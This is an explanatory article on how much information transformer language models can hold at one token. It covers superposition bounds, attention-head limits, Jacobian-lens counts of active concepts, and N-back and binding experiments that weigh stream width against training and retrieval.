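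The construction is general, and according to the post, a design made for rotations or one with more error correction would do better. A later construction in *Ping pong computation in superposition* has no noise, but it works for only one active circuit at a time. So the figure of 557 is not a limit on what networks can do, but it does suggest that formulas for infinitely wide networks greatly overstate what fits in a network of ordinary size.

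These results also weaken the objection, made against the pressure claim, that inactive procedures take up no room in the stream. In this construction, the weights of inactive procedures still turn leaked signal into noise. Fewer circuits, each serving more tasks, would reduce that noise. *Rotations in Superposition* speculates that language models may work this way, and one of its authors mentions very early results in which GPT-2 small rarely had more independent components than neurons in a layer. That evidence is thin, and it covers all the circuits in a model rather than the few active ones that matter for working memory.

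### What one attention head can combine

The results so far concern what a layer computes at one token position. A model also needs attention to bring in information from other positions, and the width of each head limits how much it can bring in. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2023) studied this limit in *Representational Strengths and Limitations of Transformers*, using a task called sparse averaging. Each position holds some data and a list of q positions, and the model must average the data at the listed positions. For example, it might average the prices of q products that a customer has picked from a long catalogue.

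The proof models an attention head as a conversation between two people, Alice and Bob. Each has a string of q bits, and they want to know whether both strings have a 1 in any of the same positions, a problem called set disjointness. The proof uses a bound from Andrew Yao's 1979 work on communication. If Alice and Bob follow a fixed procedure that always gives the right answer, they must exchange at least q bits.

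1. Bob writes his string into a text as data. The text has q pairs of positions, one for each bit. In each pair, he writes +1 at the first position if his bit is 1, and −1 if it is 0. He always writes −1 at the second.
2. Alice writes her string as a list of positions. For each pair, she lists the first position if her bit is 1 and the second if it is 0. Her list goes at the end of the text.
3. The average over her list is exactly −1 if the two strings have no 1 in common. Each shared 1 raises it by 2/q. A head that computes the average accurately enough therefore solves the problem.
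4. At the end of the text, the head turns Alice's list into a query, which is a vector of h numbers with p bits each. The head compares this query with vectors from the other positions to decide how much weight each one gets.
5. Alice can therefore send the query to Bob, who has everything else he needs to finish the calculation. This takes about h·p bits.
6. Since no procedure can use fewer than q bits, h·p must be at least about q.

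If q is 4, Alice has 1010, and Bob has 0110, then the average is (−1 − 1 + 1 − 1)/4 = −½. This is above −1, so the strings share a 1, in the third place.

OpenAI's largest GPT-3 model (2020) has h = 128, so at 16 bits per number a query holds 2,048 bits. One head could therefore average at most about 2,048 freely chosen positions, ignoring the theorem's constant. GPT-3 reads at most 2,048 tokens, so the bound hardly restricts it. But real heads may fall well short of the bound. To average q positions in a text of N tokens, Sanford and colleagues' construction needs on the order of q·log N numbers. With GPT-3's h, that would allow only about 17 positions, again ignoring constants.

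The limit applies to the width and precision of a single head in a single layer. The residual stream is much wider, and other heads and layers can do part of the computation. *Transformers Provably Learn Sparse Token Selection While Fully-Connected Nets Cannot* (2024) shows that attention's advantage over fully connected networks on this kind of task also holds for average inputs and for models trained by gradient descent.

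Sanford and colleagues also proved a bound for a whole layer with H heads, each of dimension h, computing at p bits of precision. Given N numbers, the layer must determine for each one whether it and two others add up to a multiple of some fixed number. This requires H·h·p to be at least of order N/log log N. In GPT-3, H·h equals the width of the residual stream, 12,288, so the bound in effect sets a minimum for width times precision. At 16 bits, that product is about 197,000 bits, and a text would have to be hundreds of thousands of tokens long before the bound could matter. Some current models read texts of that length, but they have dozens of layers, and the bound covers only a single layer. Sanford and colleagues conjectured that the task is also hard for deeper transformers.

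### Lookups that depend on other lookups

Other theorems use function composition. Suppose a text lists the mother of each of n people and the birthplace of each mother, then asks where Ana's mother was born. The model has to find the mother before it knows which birthplace to look for. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, 2024) proves that a single transformer layer can't do this reliably when n is large compared with the size of the layer.

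All heads in a layer look things up at the same time, so the last position can't first get the mother's name and then use it to fetch her birthplace. What it fetches has to cover every possible mother. A full list that assigns one of n birthplaces to each of n mothers takes n·log₂ n bits. A layer with 32 heads, each outputting 128 16-bit numbers, delivers 65,536 bits to one position, enough for a list of about 5,300 mothers.

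This limit combines the number of heads, their width and their precision. It applies only to a single layer, because two layers can do the lookups one after the other. Peng and colleagues also point out that the theorem allows the layer some chance of answering correctly. *Limits of Deep Learning* (2024) applies the same task to single layers of state-space models, which use a running summary instead of attention, so the difficulty isn't limited to attention.

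Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, extended the argument to L-layer models that read from left to right, as current language models do. They treat parts of the text as players who exchange messages, with one round of messages per layer. Each message holds 2·H·h·p bits, or 131,072 in the example above. The players can do unlimited calculation between rounds, so the bound doesn't depend on what the MLP layers can compute.

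For any fixed L, a model with L layers provably needs H·h·p to grow as some power of the text's length to compose L functions in sequence. This matters in theory because it shows that a few extra layers cannot remove every such limit. But the exponent becomes very small as L increases. For a model with dozens of layers, the required width is far below any real model's, so depth matters much more than width for this task.

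### Limited bandwidth between positions

These theorems bound what a transformer of a given size could do with the best possible weights. Trained models may pass on much less information than those weights would allow. In *Lost in Transmission*, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) asked which tasks would be hard if attention could reliably carry only a small amount of information.

In one model, the text can be cut into two parts at any point. The second part receives a summary of the first, of at most a bits, and can also fetch at most b individual tokens from it. A task is easy if some fixed a and b are enough for texts of any length. Finding one item in a list is easy because the second part can fetch it directly. Deciding whether a chain of roads connects two towns is hard because, if the text lists half of the roads before the cut, a short summary can't record every connection that might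 matter later.

Schnabel and colleagues then tested versions of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. The models did well on the easy tasks but failed on hard ones, even when these were fairly small. This match with the theory is good evidence that the amount of information a task must carry between positions helps determine its difficulty. It is weaker evidence for the capacity claim, because the values of a and b don't come from a model's width, head count or precision, and the experiments didn't vary any of these. The raw capacity of the layers is also far larger than such small tasks need, which suggests that the models had not learned to use it well. The tests are from 2025, so their error rates are a poor guide to current models. Schnabel and colleagues also proved that chain of thought can break any of the hard tasks into easy steps.

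## How many concepts do trained models hold at one token?

The most detailed counts so far come from Anthropic's July 2026 paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which measured them in the company's large language model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The counts vary with the method. In the middle layers, about 25 word-linked directions are active at a typical token. When the model reads a list of unrelated words, about six of those words are present at one token across the middle layers combined, but only one or two at a single layer. These numbers are small enough that they might be compared with human working memory, but they leave out most of what the residual stream contains, and the experiments did not vary its width.

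### How the Jacobian lens works

The paper's method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, finds directions in the residual stream that make the model more likely to produce a particular word, next or later in the text. It first measures how a small change to the vector at one layer changes the vector at the last layer. If each vector has d dimensions, the result is a d by d matrix called a Jacobian. The entry in row i and column j is the change in dimension i of the final vector per unit of change in dimension j of the earlier one.

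Anthropic computed these tables for 1,000 passages of 128 tokens and averaged them:

Jₗ = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(l, t)

Here h(l, t) is the residual vector at layer l and token position t. The average is over all passages and all pairs of positions with t′ ≥ t. Multiplying Jₗ by the matrix that turns a final vector into token scores gives a matrix with one row, called a J-lens vector, for each token in the vocabulary. Apart from a rescaling step, the dot product of a residual vector with the J-lens vector for "spider" estimates how strongly that vector disposes the model to say "spider".

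The averaging matters because a direction can have different effects in different texts. In the unfinished sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a direction that represents spiders pushes the model towards "8". Over a thousand unrelated passages, it typically makes the word "spider" more likely. When the model reads the unfinished sentence, the J-lens finds "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing "spider" with "ant" in those layers changes the answer to 6, so the model was using it.

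### Counting active directions

A model has more J-lens vectors than dimensions, so many combinations of them add up to the same residual vector. To count the concepts, Anthropic looked for a combination that uses only a few J-lens vectors, all with positive strengths. It searched by repeated subtraction, like the earlier method for reading packed features, with the J-lens vectors as candidates. The resulting combination reproduces part of the residual vector, called the J-space component.

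With so many candidates, some will match part of the remainder by chance. Anthropic therefore ran a control with an equally large set of random directions, and stopped counting once another J-lens vector helped less than another random direction. This count, which Anthropic calls occupancy, is close to zero in the first third of the layers, then rises to a median of about 25 and stays there through the middle layers, though it varies from text to text.

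Together, the active vectors explain at most 10% of the variance in the residual stream beyond what random directions explain. *J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, points out that this does not mean the vectors occupy 10% of the dimensions or carry 10% of the information. They can also affect the model's output more than their share of the variance suggests. In one experiment, Anthropic asked the model to think of an item from a category and name it, then swapped in its representation of a different item. Only 6–7% of the variance of such a representation lay in the J-space, but swapping that part put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when Anthropic swapped the rest, scaled to the same size.

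Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, puts the capacity at "a few dozen concepts at a time". The paper it summarizes warns against treating occupancy as a count of concepts, because several J-lens vectors may jointly represent one concept. The vectors are also not independent. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) shows that each one is a mixture of the same underlying directions, those whose effects on the output remain after averaging. The mixtures for two related words can be very similar.

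### Words from a list

To count concepts more directly, Anthropic gave the model lists of 80 words separated by commas. At each comma, the J-lens ranked every token in the vocabulary by how strongly the residual vector pushes the model toward outputting it. A list word counted as present if it reached the top 25 in at least one middle layer.

When the model read a list of unrelated words, about six of the words it had already read were present across its layers at any comma. The number stayed flat as the list grew, and words earlier than the most recent few dropped out. When Anthropic repeated the count at a single layer, about four fifths of the way through the model, it found only one or two words. Different layers can hold different words, so the total across layers is higher than the count at any one layer.

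| Measurement | Result | What it counts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sparse combination at one layer | About 25 | J-lens vectors that improve the reconstruction by more than chance, whatever they represent |
| List words, middle layers together | About 6 | Words already read that rank in the top 25 somewhere in the middle layers |
| List words, one layer | 1 or 2 | Words already read that rank in the top 25 at that layer |

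The single-layer count is the closest to the number of separate items one layer can use, because a layer can read only the vector at its own depth. The count of six includes items that may be present at different stages of processing. The 25 active vectors also include near-synonyms and words about the task or topic, which need not be on the list.

The result was very different when all 80 words in the list belonged to one category. Nearly all of them were present after the model had read only the first few. The paper's explanation is that the model represents the shared category, which the J-lens shows as many individual members of that category.

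Overlapping directions would produce this pattern. In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) measured the overlap between J-lens vectors in Ouro, an open model with 2.6 billion parameters. With all vectors scaled to length 1, the average dot product was 0.39 between two animals and 0.67 between two months. The typical overlap between random directions in 4,096 dimensions is about 0.016. A residual vector that contained only "shark" at strength 1 would therefore give the other animals an average reading of 0.39, enough to lift many of them above unrelated words. A readout that lists eighty animals could thus come from a single concept in the residual vector.

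The same overlap may make the counts for unrelated words too low. After Claude had read only "shark", the readout also included "whale", "fish", "swimming", "submarine" and "ocean". If each word the model holds adds ten neighbours to the readout, only two words and their neighbours fit in the top 25. Anthropic found that the main pattern did not depend on the exact cutoff, but the absolute numbers are less certain. Wang and Reid counted list words with a sparse combination, which rarely selects near-duplicates, and found about double the number they found by ranking, or more.

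The lists also show that words leave the readout mainly because the topic changes, and much less because of how many words the model has read since. After eight animals, a single colour word removed most of the animals from the readout. In lists made of four blocks of 20 words, each block from a different category, the old category disappeared within a few words of the switch. Within a block, words stayed in the readout long after the model had read them.

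This could mean that only one category fits at a time, but a simpler explanation is that the model had little use for the earlier ones. Once a list has moved on to colours, animals no longer help much in predicting the next word. The model also had no reason to keep every word at the current token, because its attention heads can fetch an earlier word if needed. The experiment measured what the model carried while reading, which may be less than the most it can carry.

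### Two tasks at once

A second experiment asked the model to copy a sentence while concentrating on either two concepts, such as citrus fruits and farm animals, or a concept and a calculation, such as 3² − 2. The sentence was unrelated to both, so the J-lens readings at its tokens reveal what the model was holding in the background.

Anthropic took every token where one task appeared in the top ten J-lens words and checked whether the other task did too. For comparison, it paired readings from separate prompts that each contained only one of the tasks. These pairs show how often both tasks would be expected to appear together if neither affected the other.

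| Held together | Both present at the same token | Control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two concepts | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| A concept and a computed answer | 0.09 | 0.29 |

Two concepts appeared at the same token about as often as chance predicts. At the token "ook" in "crookedly", for example, citrus words alternated with farm-animal words in the ranking. This makes it unlikely that animal words disappeared from the colour lists because there was no room for a second category.

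A concept and a computed answer appeared at the same token less than a third as often as expected from the control. They mostly appeared at different tokens, such as citrus fruits at "ook" and the answer at the next word, "on". This separation kept the overall loss in performance small, but the calculation was impaired more than the concept. Its answer reached the top five somewhere in the copied sentence in 95% of trials when the calculation was the only task, and in 72% when the model also had to hold a concept.

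Lack of room in the vector is a poor explanation for this conflict. By the earlier estimate, one more feature of equal strength adds an error of only about 0.016 to each reading at a width of 4,096, and a second concept caused no such conflict. Unlike a concept, a calculation takes several steps. For 3² − 2, the J-lens showed "arithmetic", then "nine", then "seven" at successively later layers. The experiment did not identify the mechanism, but those steps may need attention heads or neurons that would otherwise keep the concept active. If so, the limit is on processing, and a wider stream would not remove it.

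Wang and Reid ran a similar test on Ouro and two other open models. The concept appeared in 17 of 21 trials with Ouro and in 6 and 7 trials with the other two. The answer to the calculation appeared in at most three trials with any model. These models may be bad at silent arithmetic, so the result is weak evidence about whether the tasks compete.

### What the lens leaves out

J-lens vectors exist only for single tokens. "Blackmail" is more than one token in Claude's vocabulary, so it shows up as "black", and "photosynthesis" shows up as "phot". Anthropic also tried a method that takes more compute, training other models to describe a residual vector in short phrases. With ten phrases of four tokens each, it accounted for 31% of the variance in Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. That figure can't be compared directly with the 10% above, because the method first rescaled the variance so that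 no direction dominated. But it suggests that the apparent size of the J-space depends on the vocabulary used to describe it. One of the phrases was "this dosage be toxic", which could be counted as one concept or several.

Unlike a list of words, a phrase also records how its parts are related. "Dog", "man" and "bite" might all be active without any indication of who bit whom. Psychologists call a stored link between two contents a binding. *A Bag of Concepts?* (2026) looked for bindings between roles and the words that fill them in open Gemma 3 and Qwen3.6 models. Simple classifiers did no better with the J-space component than with a random part of the residual stream of matching size. With the best tuning, accuracy was 0.645 for the J-space and 0.678 to 0.724 for the random part. The bindings may lie mostly elsewhere in the stream, or in a form that such classifiers cannot detect, but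 in either case a count of J-lens vectors does not include them.

Models clearly use some contents outside the J-space. When Claude continued a passage with a fixed line width, it broke its lines at roughly the right column, which requires tracking the character count. No numbers appeared in the J-lens readout, although they appeared at twenty positions when the prompt asked for the length of a line instead. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar case in Llama-3.1-8B. It took a decision that drew on evidence and split the residual vectors behind it into a J-space component, made of up to 25 J-lens vectors, and a remainder. The remainder carried the full effect on the decision.

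The lens may also miss contents that the model is holding for later. Wang and Reid argue that it can detect only what is influencing the next token, so it cannot distinguish an idle memory from an absent one. This slightly overstates the problem, because the formula also averages over effects on later tokens. But a word that would affect the output only after an unusual question could easily disappear in the average. The lens also fails in the early layers, which *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) attributes to the difference between the model's nonlinear response and the lens's linear approximation. Anthropic leaves open whether the first third of the model has no such contents or the lens cannot read them.

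### Does width set the limit?

Anthropic used a sparse autoencoder to estimate how many of the model's features lie outside the J-space. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite residual vectors as sums of a few features from a large dictionary. Excluding features that directly drive the next word, at most about 15% of the features at any layer belonged to the J-space. The rest included features for the first digit of a page range in a citation and for the loop variable in code.

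Features outside the J-space can interfere with its contents, so the J-space's small share does not show that there is spare capacity. A rough calculation suggests this interference could be large enough to matter.

Claude's width is not public, so this estimate uses d = 4,096 and a residual vector of length 1. If 25 nearly perpendicular J-lens vectors share 10% of the variance equally, each has a strength of √(0.1/25), or 0.063. If the other 90% of the variance behaved like random directions, it would add an error of about √(0.9/4,096), or 0.015, to each reading. The signal would be about four times the error, compared with more than ten times in the earlier example of 37 active features. With a threshold at half the signal, a layer that checked 100,000 words would wrongly detect more than a thousand of them. Doubling the width would allow twice as many vectors at the same reliability.

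The calculation probably overstates the problem, because training can keep other features away from the directions that matter most, and a layer doesn't have to check every word in the vocabulary. Still, the calculation makes the small size of the J-space only weak evidence against the capacity claim. The small size isn't evidence for the claim either, since a model might hold few words at a token because more wouldn't be useful.

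### Counts in open models

Anthropic's paper leaves open how the J-space changes with model size. Its larger models tended to show a concept more often when the prompt told them to think about it, but this measures how reliably one concept appears, not how many the J-space can hold at one token.

Outside researchers have replicated parts of the work in open models. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, by Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, describes the J-space as "working memory" for intermediate variables and reports that the core claims hold in Qwen3.6-27B. This supports the existence of the J-space, but results from a single model cannot show the effect of model size.

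The forum post *Models are blind outside the J-space, NLAs aren't* reports that J-lens directions explain 6.1% of concept representations at one layer of Llama-3.3-70B, close to the 6–7% in Claude. The figures are hard to compare because Anthropic used combinations of 16 J-lens vectors chosen separately for each concept, while the post used the top 200 directions of the Jacobian. Also, 200 random directions in an 8,192-dimensional stream would already explain about 2.4%.

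Elie's *J-space, open models* reports on "capacity scaling", where capacity means the number of independent directions that the J-lens vectors of 4,096 common tokens effectively span. That number is between 200 and 600. It is closer to a dictionary size than to the number of concepts present at once, which it does not measure. Elie calls the project "vibe coded" and says an AI model ran the experiments almost autonomously.

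Only Wang and Reid counted list words in models of different sizes. Two of their models, Ouro and Huginn, are looped transformers, which run the same layers several times for each token. Qwen3.6-27B is a standard transformer.

| Model | Parameters | List words present, by ranking | List words present, by sparse combination | Variance explained by 50 J-lens vectors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
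| Qwen3.6-27B | 27 billion | 0.7 | 2.0 | 4.3% |
| Huginn | 3.5 billion | 1.8 | 3.6 | 10.2% |
| Ouro | 2.6 billion | 2.4 | 4.9 | 21.5% |

The smallest model has the highest count on every measure. The ranking matches how easily the lens can read each model, and Wang and Reid interpret their counts as showing what their instruments can detect, rather than that small models remember more. The effect of changing the method supports this interpretation. When they ignored J-lens vectors weaker than 5% of the residual vector's length, the count for Qwen fell from 2.0 to 0.1, while the count for Ouro barely changed.

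Anthropic's original count of active J-lens vectors was about 25, and its count for unrelated list words was about six. Wang and Reid treat the 25 as a number of words and describe all three models as far below it. Ouro's 4.9 is not far from six, although Wang and Reid used lists in four blocks of 20, which may not be comparable with Anthropic's unrelated lists.

This comparison could not have isolated the effect of width, even with a perfect lens, because the three models also differ in architecture and training. Isolating it would require models trained on the same data, with the same depth and number of attention heads, that differ only in residual stream width.

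## Do failures on memory tasks come from the width of the stream?

Language models make more mistakes on memory tests as the number of items grows, much as people do. Most of these tests don't require a model to hold all the items in one residual vector, so the mistakes aren't direct evidence for the capacity claim. On N-back and binding, the two tests this section mainly covers, what a model has learned seems to matter more than the width of its stream.

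### N-back, binding and four explanations

In an N-back test, the model reads a series of letters and must decide whether each one matches the letter N places earlier. With N = 2, the last letter of k, t, r, t is a match, because the letter two places earlier is also t. The last letter of r, t, k, r is not a match, because the earlier r is three places back. Psychologists call this kind of near miss a lure.

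In a binding test, the model reads a list of pairs and must recall one of them. It might read "Anna: paint. Omar: cook. Lena: drive.", followed by some unrelated text, and then have to complete "The task for Omar is:". Experimenters make the test harder by adding pairs or lengthening the unrelated text.

The letters or pairs are spread across many earlier positions, and attention heads can still read them when the model answers. A person doing 3-back has to remember the last three letters, while a transformer only has to fetch one of them and compare it with the current letter. Its failures have at least four possible explanations.

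| Explanation | What goes wrong | What should help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Storage width | A residual vector has too few dimensions for what it must hold | A wider stream |
| Retrieval | Attention heads fetch from the wrong positions | Sharper or better-aimed attention |
| Interference at readout | The right content arrives, but other content distorts the answer | Removing the other content |
| Training | The model has not learned a procedure that the task needs | Practice on the task at the same width |

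Failures on memory tasks can have overlapping causes. A narrow residual stream can cause interference at readout, and more training might improve retrieval. Width is a cause only if adding dimensions, with everything else unchanged, would reduce the errors.

Digit tests suggest that models rarely lose the items in a list. De Langis, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Memory, Weak Control*, found that six open models could repeat 50 digits with at least 99% accuracy. Their accuracy at repeating just 15 digits in reverse ranged from 0% for Qwen2-7B to 83% for Llama-3.1-70B. *Backward Digit Span Benchmarks Working Memory in LLMs* reports the same contrast in 15 frontier models. The reversed lists were shorter, so a lack of storage is a poor explanation for the failures. Reversal requires attention to move backwards through the list, which models have probably had little training in.

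### What goes wrong on N-back

The first detailed explanation for N-back failures was a problem with retrieval. In *Self-Attention Limits Working Memory Capacity of Transformer-Based Models*, Gong and Zhang (2024) trained transformers with one layer, one attention head and no MLP. As N increased, accuracy fell and attention spread over more positions, so they suggested that dispersed attention might cause the limit. However, most of their models with more layers or heads scored above 95%, so it was unclear whether the explanation applied to larger models.

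Gong (2026), in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, tested 15 pretrained models with 70 million to 14 billion parameters on the N-back task, in which a model reports whether each letter matches the one N places earlier. Each prompt contained three solved examples and a series of 24 letters, with the correct answers to earlier letters filled in. Gong measured performance with d′, which is zero for guessing and rises as a model distinguishes matches from non-matches more reliably. A model that detects 81% of matches but mistakes 23% of non-matches for matches has a d′ of about 1.6. The median d′ fell from 2.57 at N = 1 to 0.91 at N = 4 and 0.52 at N = 6. At N = 2, the models mistook 79% of lures, letters that matched one a place away from the target, for matches, compared with 4% of other non-matches.

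Gong then identified the five attention heads that mattered most in each model and checked where they attended when the model missed a match. They attended to the wrong place on 16% of misses at N = 2, 7% at N = 3 and 8% at N = 4 (medians across models). On most misses, attention had reached the right letter. In some of these cases the heads' output already pointed to the wrong answer, and in others it pointed to the right answer but later layers lost it.

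When the model mistook a lure for a match, the heads had usually attended to the lure, as expected if they look for earlier copies of the current letter. To answer correctly, the model must also use the distance to that copy. Gong trained a linear classifier to tell matches from lures using the residual vector at the current letter. At the best depth, the classifier was almost perfect for N = 2 and N = 3, while the model's own answers were only slightly better than chance. It also correctly classified 95% of the lures that the model had mistaken for matches at N = 2. The vector therefore contained information that the model made little use of in its answers.

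Gong tested this more directly with two interventions. Sharpening attention in the top three heads raised d′ by a median of only 0.05. Gong then removed half of the content in the directions that encode which letter is present, at every earlier letter except the target. This raised d′ by a median of 0.60, mainly because false alarms fell from 23% to 9%. Removing the same number of random directions had almost no effect. In the largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, removing letter content raised d′ on 3-back from 1.60 to 3.38, above its normal 2-back score of 2.42. The method isn't a practical fix, because the experimenter has to know which letter is the target.

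These results favour interference at readout over retrieval as the explanation for these failures, which is consistent with earlier work. In *Human-like Working Memory Interference in Large Language Models* (2026), Xiong, Li and colleagues found that models hold several items in entangled representations, and that suppressing the items' content improves performance.

Retrieval may still matter in larger models. In Qwen2.5-14B, the top heads attended elsewhere on 68% of misses at N = 2 and 51% at N = 3, far above the medians. But disabling the top ten lowered the model's d′ by only about 0.2, so those heads are less important in that model, and other heads may have attended to the right letter. Gong tested no model above 14 billion parameters.

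### How much width N-back needs

Gong's classifier almost always distinguishes matches from lures, though it reads the vector with a single weighted sum, much as one neuron would. The stream therefore has enough room to keep them apart, which is evidence against a crowded vector as the cause of interference at readout. Removing distracting letters also helped larger models more than smaller ones. Larger models are generally wider, so if extra width relieved the interference, removing the letters should have helped them less.

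A small network can do N-back with a very narrow stream. Gong trained two-layer transformers with a width of 128 on N-back from scratch, and those with learned position codes had a d′ of at least 6.4 at every N from 1 to 6. Pythia-6.9B, an open model with a width of 4,096, had a d′ of 1.00 at N = 6. Xiong and colleagues also trained a two-layer transformer to solve their working memory tasks perfectly. These small networks do nothing else, so their vectors don't have to carry the grammar, topic and other information a language model tracks. But they show that N-back itself needs little width, which makes training a better explanation than width for the failures of large models.

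Gong's experiments with recurrent networks show what a width limit could look like. An LSTM carries a single state from step to step as it reads a sequence, so it can't look back at earlier letters. With a state of 512 numbers, it solved the task at every N. With 32 numbers, its d′ fell from 8.2 at N = 1 to 1.8 at N = 6. But the LRU, another recurrent network, barely declined with 32 numbers. Even when all the items have to fit in one state, how a network uses its space can matter as much as how much space it has.

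Widening the stream may also do little to widen the part that determines the next word. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) examined that part in 18 models and found that its core had an effective size of about 3 to 7 dimensions, which did not increase with model size. This is consistent with a limit on readout that extra width doesn't remove, but the test prompts may not have required more dimensions to choose the next word.

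### How binding capacity grows with size

*In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) measured how many pairs a model can read before its recall fails. Its main measure, K₅₀, is the number of pairs at which recall has fallen halfway from its level with one pair to chance (4%). Across 11 models with up to 3 billion parameters, K₅₀ grew as the number of parameters to the power 0.82, so doubling a model's size increased K₅₀ by about 77%.

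Measured capacity grows faster than width as models get larger. Between Pythia-160M and Pythia-2.8B, the number of parameters rises 17.5-fold but the width only 3.3-fold. If capacity were proportional to width, as in the earlier estimate for active features, it would grow with parameter count with an exponent of about 0.42. The 95% confidence interval for the measured exponent is 0.67 to 1.25, which suggests that something besides width contributes. The evidence is limited because the models come from only four families and Ravulapalli and Chadha chose the formula after seeing the data. The area under the recall curve, another summary of the results, grew with an exponent of only 0.33, but it can level off when a model's capacity exceeds the range tested.

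Recall scores alone can't distinguish storage failures from retrieval failures. A model that keeps every pair but finds the right one 60% of the time scores the same as one that keeps 60% of the pairs and always finds them. *WMIP* (Hou, Jiang et al., 2026) points out a similar ambiguity in running totals, where the final answer doesn't show whether the model kept the total or recomputed it.

Other evidence suggests that the failures come from retrieval. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh and colleagues (2026) studied nine models on ten binding tasks and found that the models combine three ways of looking up a pair. One uses the pair's place in the list and becomes less reliable as the list grows. A model of all three predicted the language models' outputs with 95% agreement. Ravulapalli and Chadha tried to predict individual errors in seven models. A pair's place in the list helped predict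 them, but the overlap between the vectors for the names added almost nothing. They measured those vectors at the names, before the assigned tasks appeared, so crowding at the final position could still contribute to the errors.

### Pythia's flat result

Ravulapalli and Chadha also tested models with up to 12 billion parameters, using a coarser measure, k*, which is the smallest tested number of pairs at which recall falls below the halfway point. Five of these models came from the Pythia family, which is useful here because its models all trained on the same data in the same order. The table combines their results with Gong's N-back scores and the dimensions from *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023).

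| Model | Width | Layers | Heads per layer | Binding, k* | N-back d′, N = 2 | N-back d′, N = 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia-410M | 1,024 | 24 | 16 | 3 | 1.76 | 0.44 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 24 | 16 | 4 | 2.21 | 0.80 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2,560 | 32 | 32 | 6 | 2.10 | 0.63 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 32 | 32 | 4 | 1.93 | 1.00 |
| Pythia-12B | 5,120 | 36 | 40 | 4 | not tested | not tested |

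From the smallest model to the largest, width grows fivefold and parameter count 29-fold, but k* stays between 3 and 6. If width limited capacity proportionally, k* should have risen from 3 to about 15. The test could have detected such a rise, because other models reached 16 and 24.

Two pairs of models in the table come close to testing width alone. Pythia-1.4B is twice as wide as Pythia-410M, with the same numbers of layers and heads, and its k* is 4 instead of 3. Pythia-6.9B is 1.6 times as wide as Pythia-2.8B, again with the same numbers of layers and heads, but its k* is lower. In both pairs the wider model also has larger heads and MLP layers, which should have helped it. The N-back results are slightly stronger evidence for an effect of width. Pythia-1.4B scored higher than Pythia-410M at every N, and Pythia-6.9B scored higher than Pythia-2.8B at four of the six values. Part of Pythia-1.4B's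 advantage may come from its overall size, since Pythia-1B is just as wide but has fewer layers and heads, and it scored lower than Pythia-1.4B at five of the six values of N.

Models of equal width can also have very different capacities. Biderman and colleagues list two of Meta's OPT models, OPT-1.3B and OPT-6.7B, as equivalent in architecture to Pythia-1.4B and Pythia-6.9B. Ravulapalli and Chadha measured a k* of 10 for OPT-1.3B and 24, the test's maximum, for OPT-6.7B. Both Pythia models scored 4. A width of 4,096 is therefore enough for at least 24 pairs on this test, and something other than width must explain Pythia-6.9B's score. Differences in training are a likely cause, although the architectures aren't identical, because Pythia runs its attention and MLP layers in parallel.

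Training also seems to matter across the wider set of models. The median k* was 3 for models with older training recipes and 16 for those with modern ones. A recipe includes data, architecture and training settings, so the comparison doesn't identify the cause. In the K₅₀ measurements, which stop at 3 billion parameters, the recipe made no detectable difference after controlling for model size. However, only three of those 11 models had modern recipes.

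The absolute numbers depend heavily on the measurement method. OPT-1.3B has a k* of 10 but a K₅₀ of 38, although both estimate the same halfway point. The flat Pythia result is good evidence that width wasn't the main limit on those models in that version of the test, but it doesn't rule out an effect on better-trained models with more pairs to remember.

### Unrelated text and direct practice

Adding 256 tokens of unrelated text between the list and the question reduced K₅₀ to about 54% of its original value when the halfway point was taken from the test without the extra text. When Ravulapalli and Chadha recalculated the halfway point from each model's recall of a single pair with the extra text present, the median K₅₀ was 96% of the original.

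The two figures differ because the halfway point depends on how well the model recalls a single pair. Suppose it recalls a single pair 94% of the time and chance is 4%, so the halfway point is 49%. If the extra text lowers single-pair recall to 74%, the halfway point drops to 39%, and the model can handle more pairs before its recall falls that far. The extra text mostly made recall less reliable even with one pair, and had much less influence on the effect of adding more pairs. This is hard to explain by a vector running out of room as pairs accumulate, but either failed retrieval or interference at readout could produce it.

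The extra text also removed most of the advantage of high-capacity models. Across eight models, recall with eight pairs ranged from 27% to 96% without extra text, and from 10% to 31% with 256 extra tokens. A model may therefore have enough capacity for a short list and still fail to recall it in a long document.

Ravulapalli and Chadha also trained a transformer with only 5 million parameters directly on the binding task. It handled 3.7 pairs, 26 times the 0.14 pairs that the formula for pretrained models predicts at that size. This ratio means little, because the prediction is below one pair and the two numbers measure different things. The 3.7 comes from the share of training runs that learned the task at each load. Even so, the small model could learn to handle about as many pairs as Pythia-12B does without training on the task. Among runs that succeeded, doubling the number of pairs required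 four to six times as many training steps.

### First values and latest values

Models also have trouble when a text keeps changing the value of the same item. In *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, Chattaraj and Raj (2026) gave 39 models long lists that assigned each of 46 categories up to 300 values in turn. "Visual art", for example, might start as "impressionism" and later become "baroque". They then asked for the first or the latest value.

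Every model did better overall when asked for a category's first value than for its latest. With three values per category, average accuracy was about 94% for both questions. With 300, it was 25% for first values and 3% for latest values. The most common error was giving no value when asked for the first, and giving an earlier value from the same category when asked for the latest.

Model size explained 49% of the variation in performance on first values, but only 6% on latest values. Chattaraj and Raj suggest that superposition could explain the difference. In their account, larger models have more room to store first values without later ones overwriting them, while choosing the latest value depends on attention. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results and did not test it inside the models.

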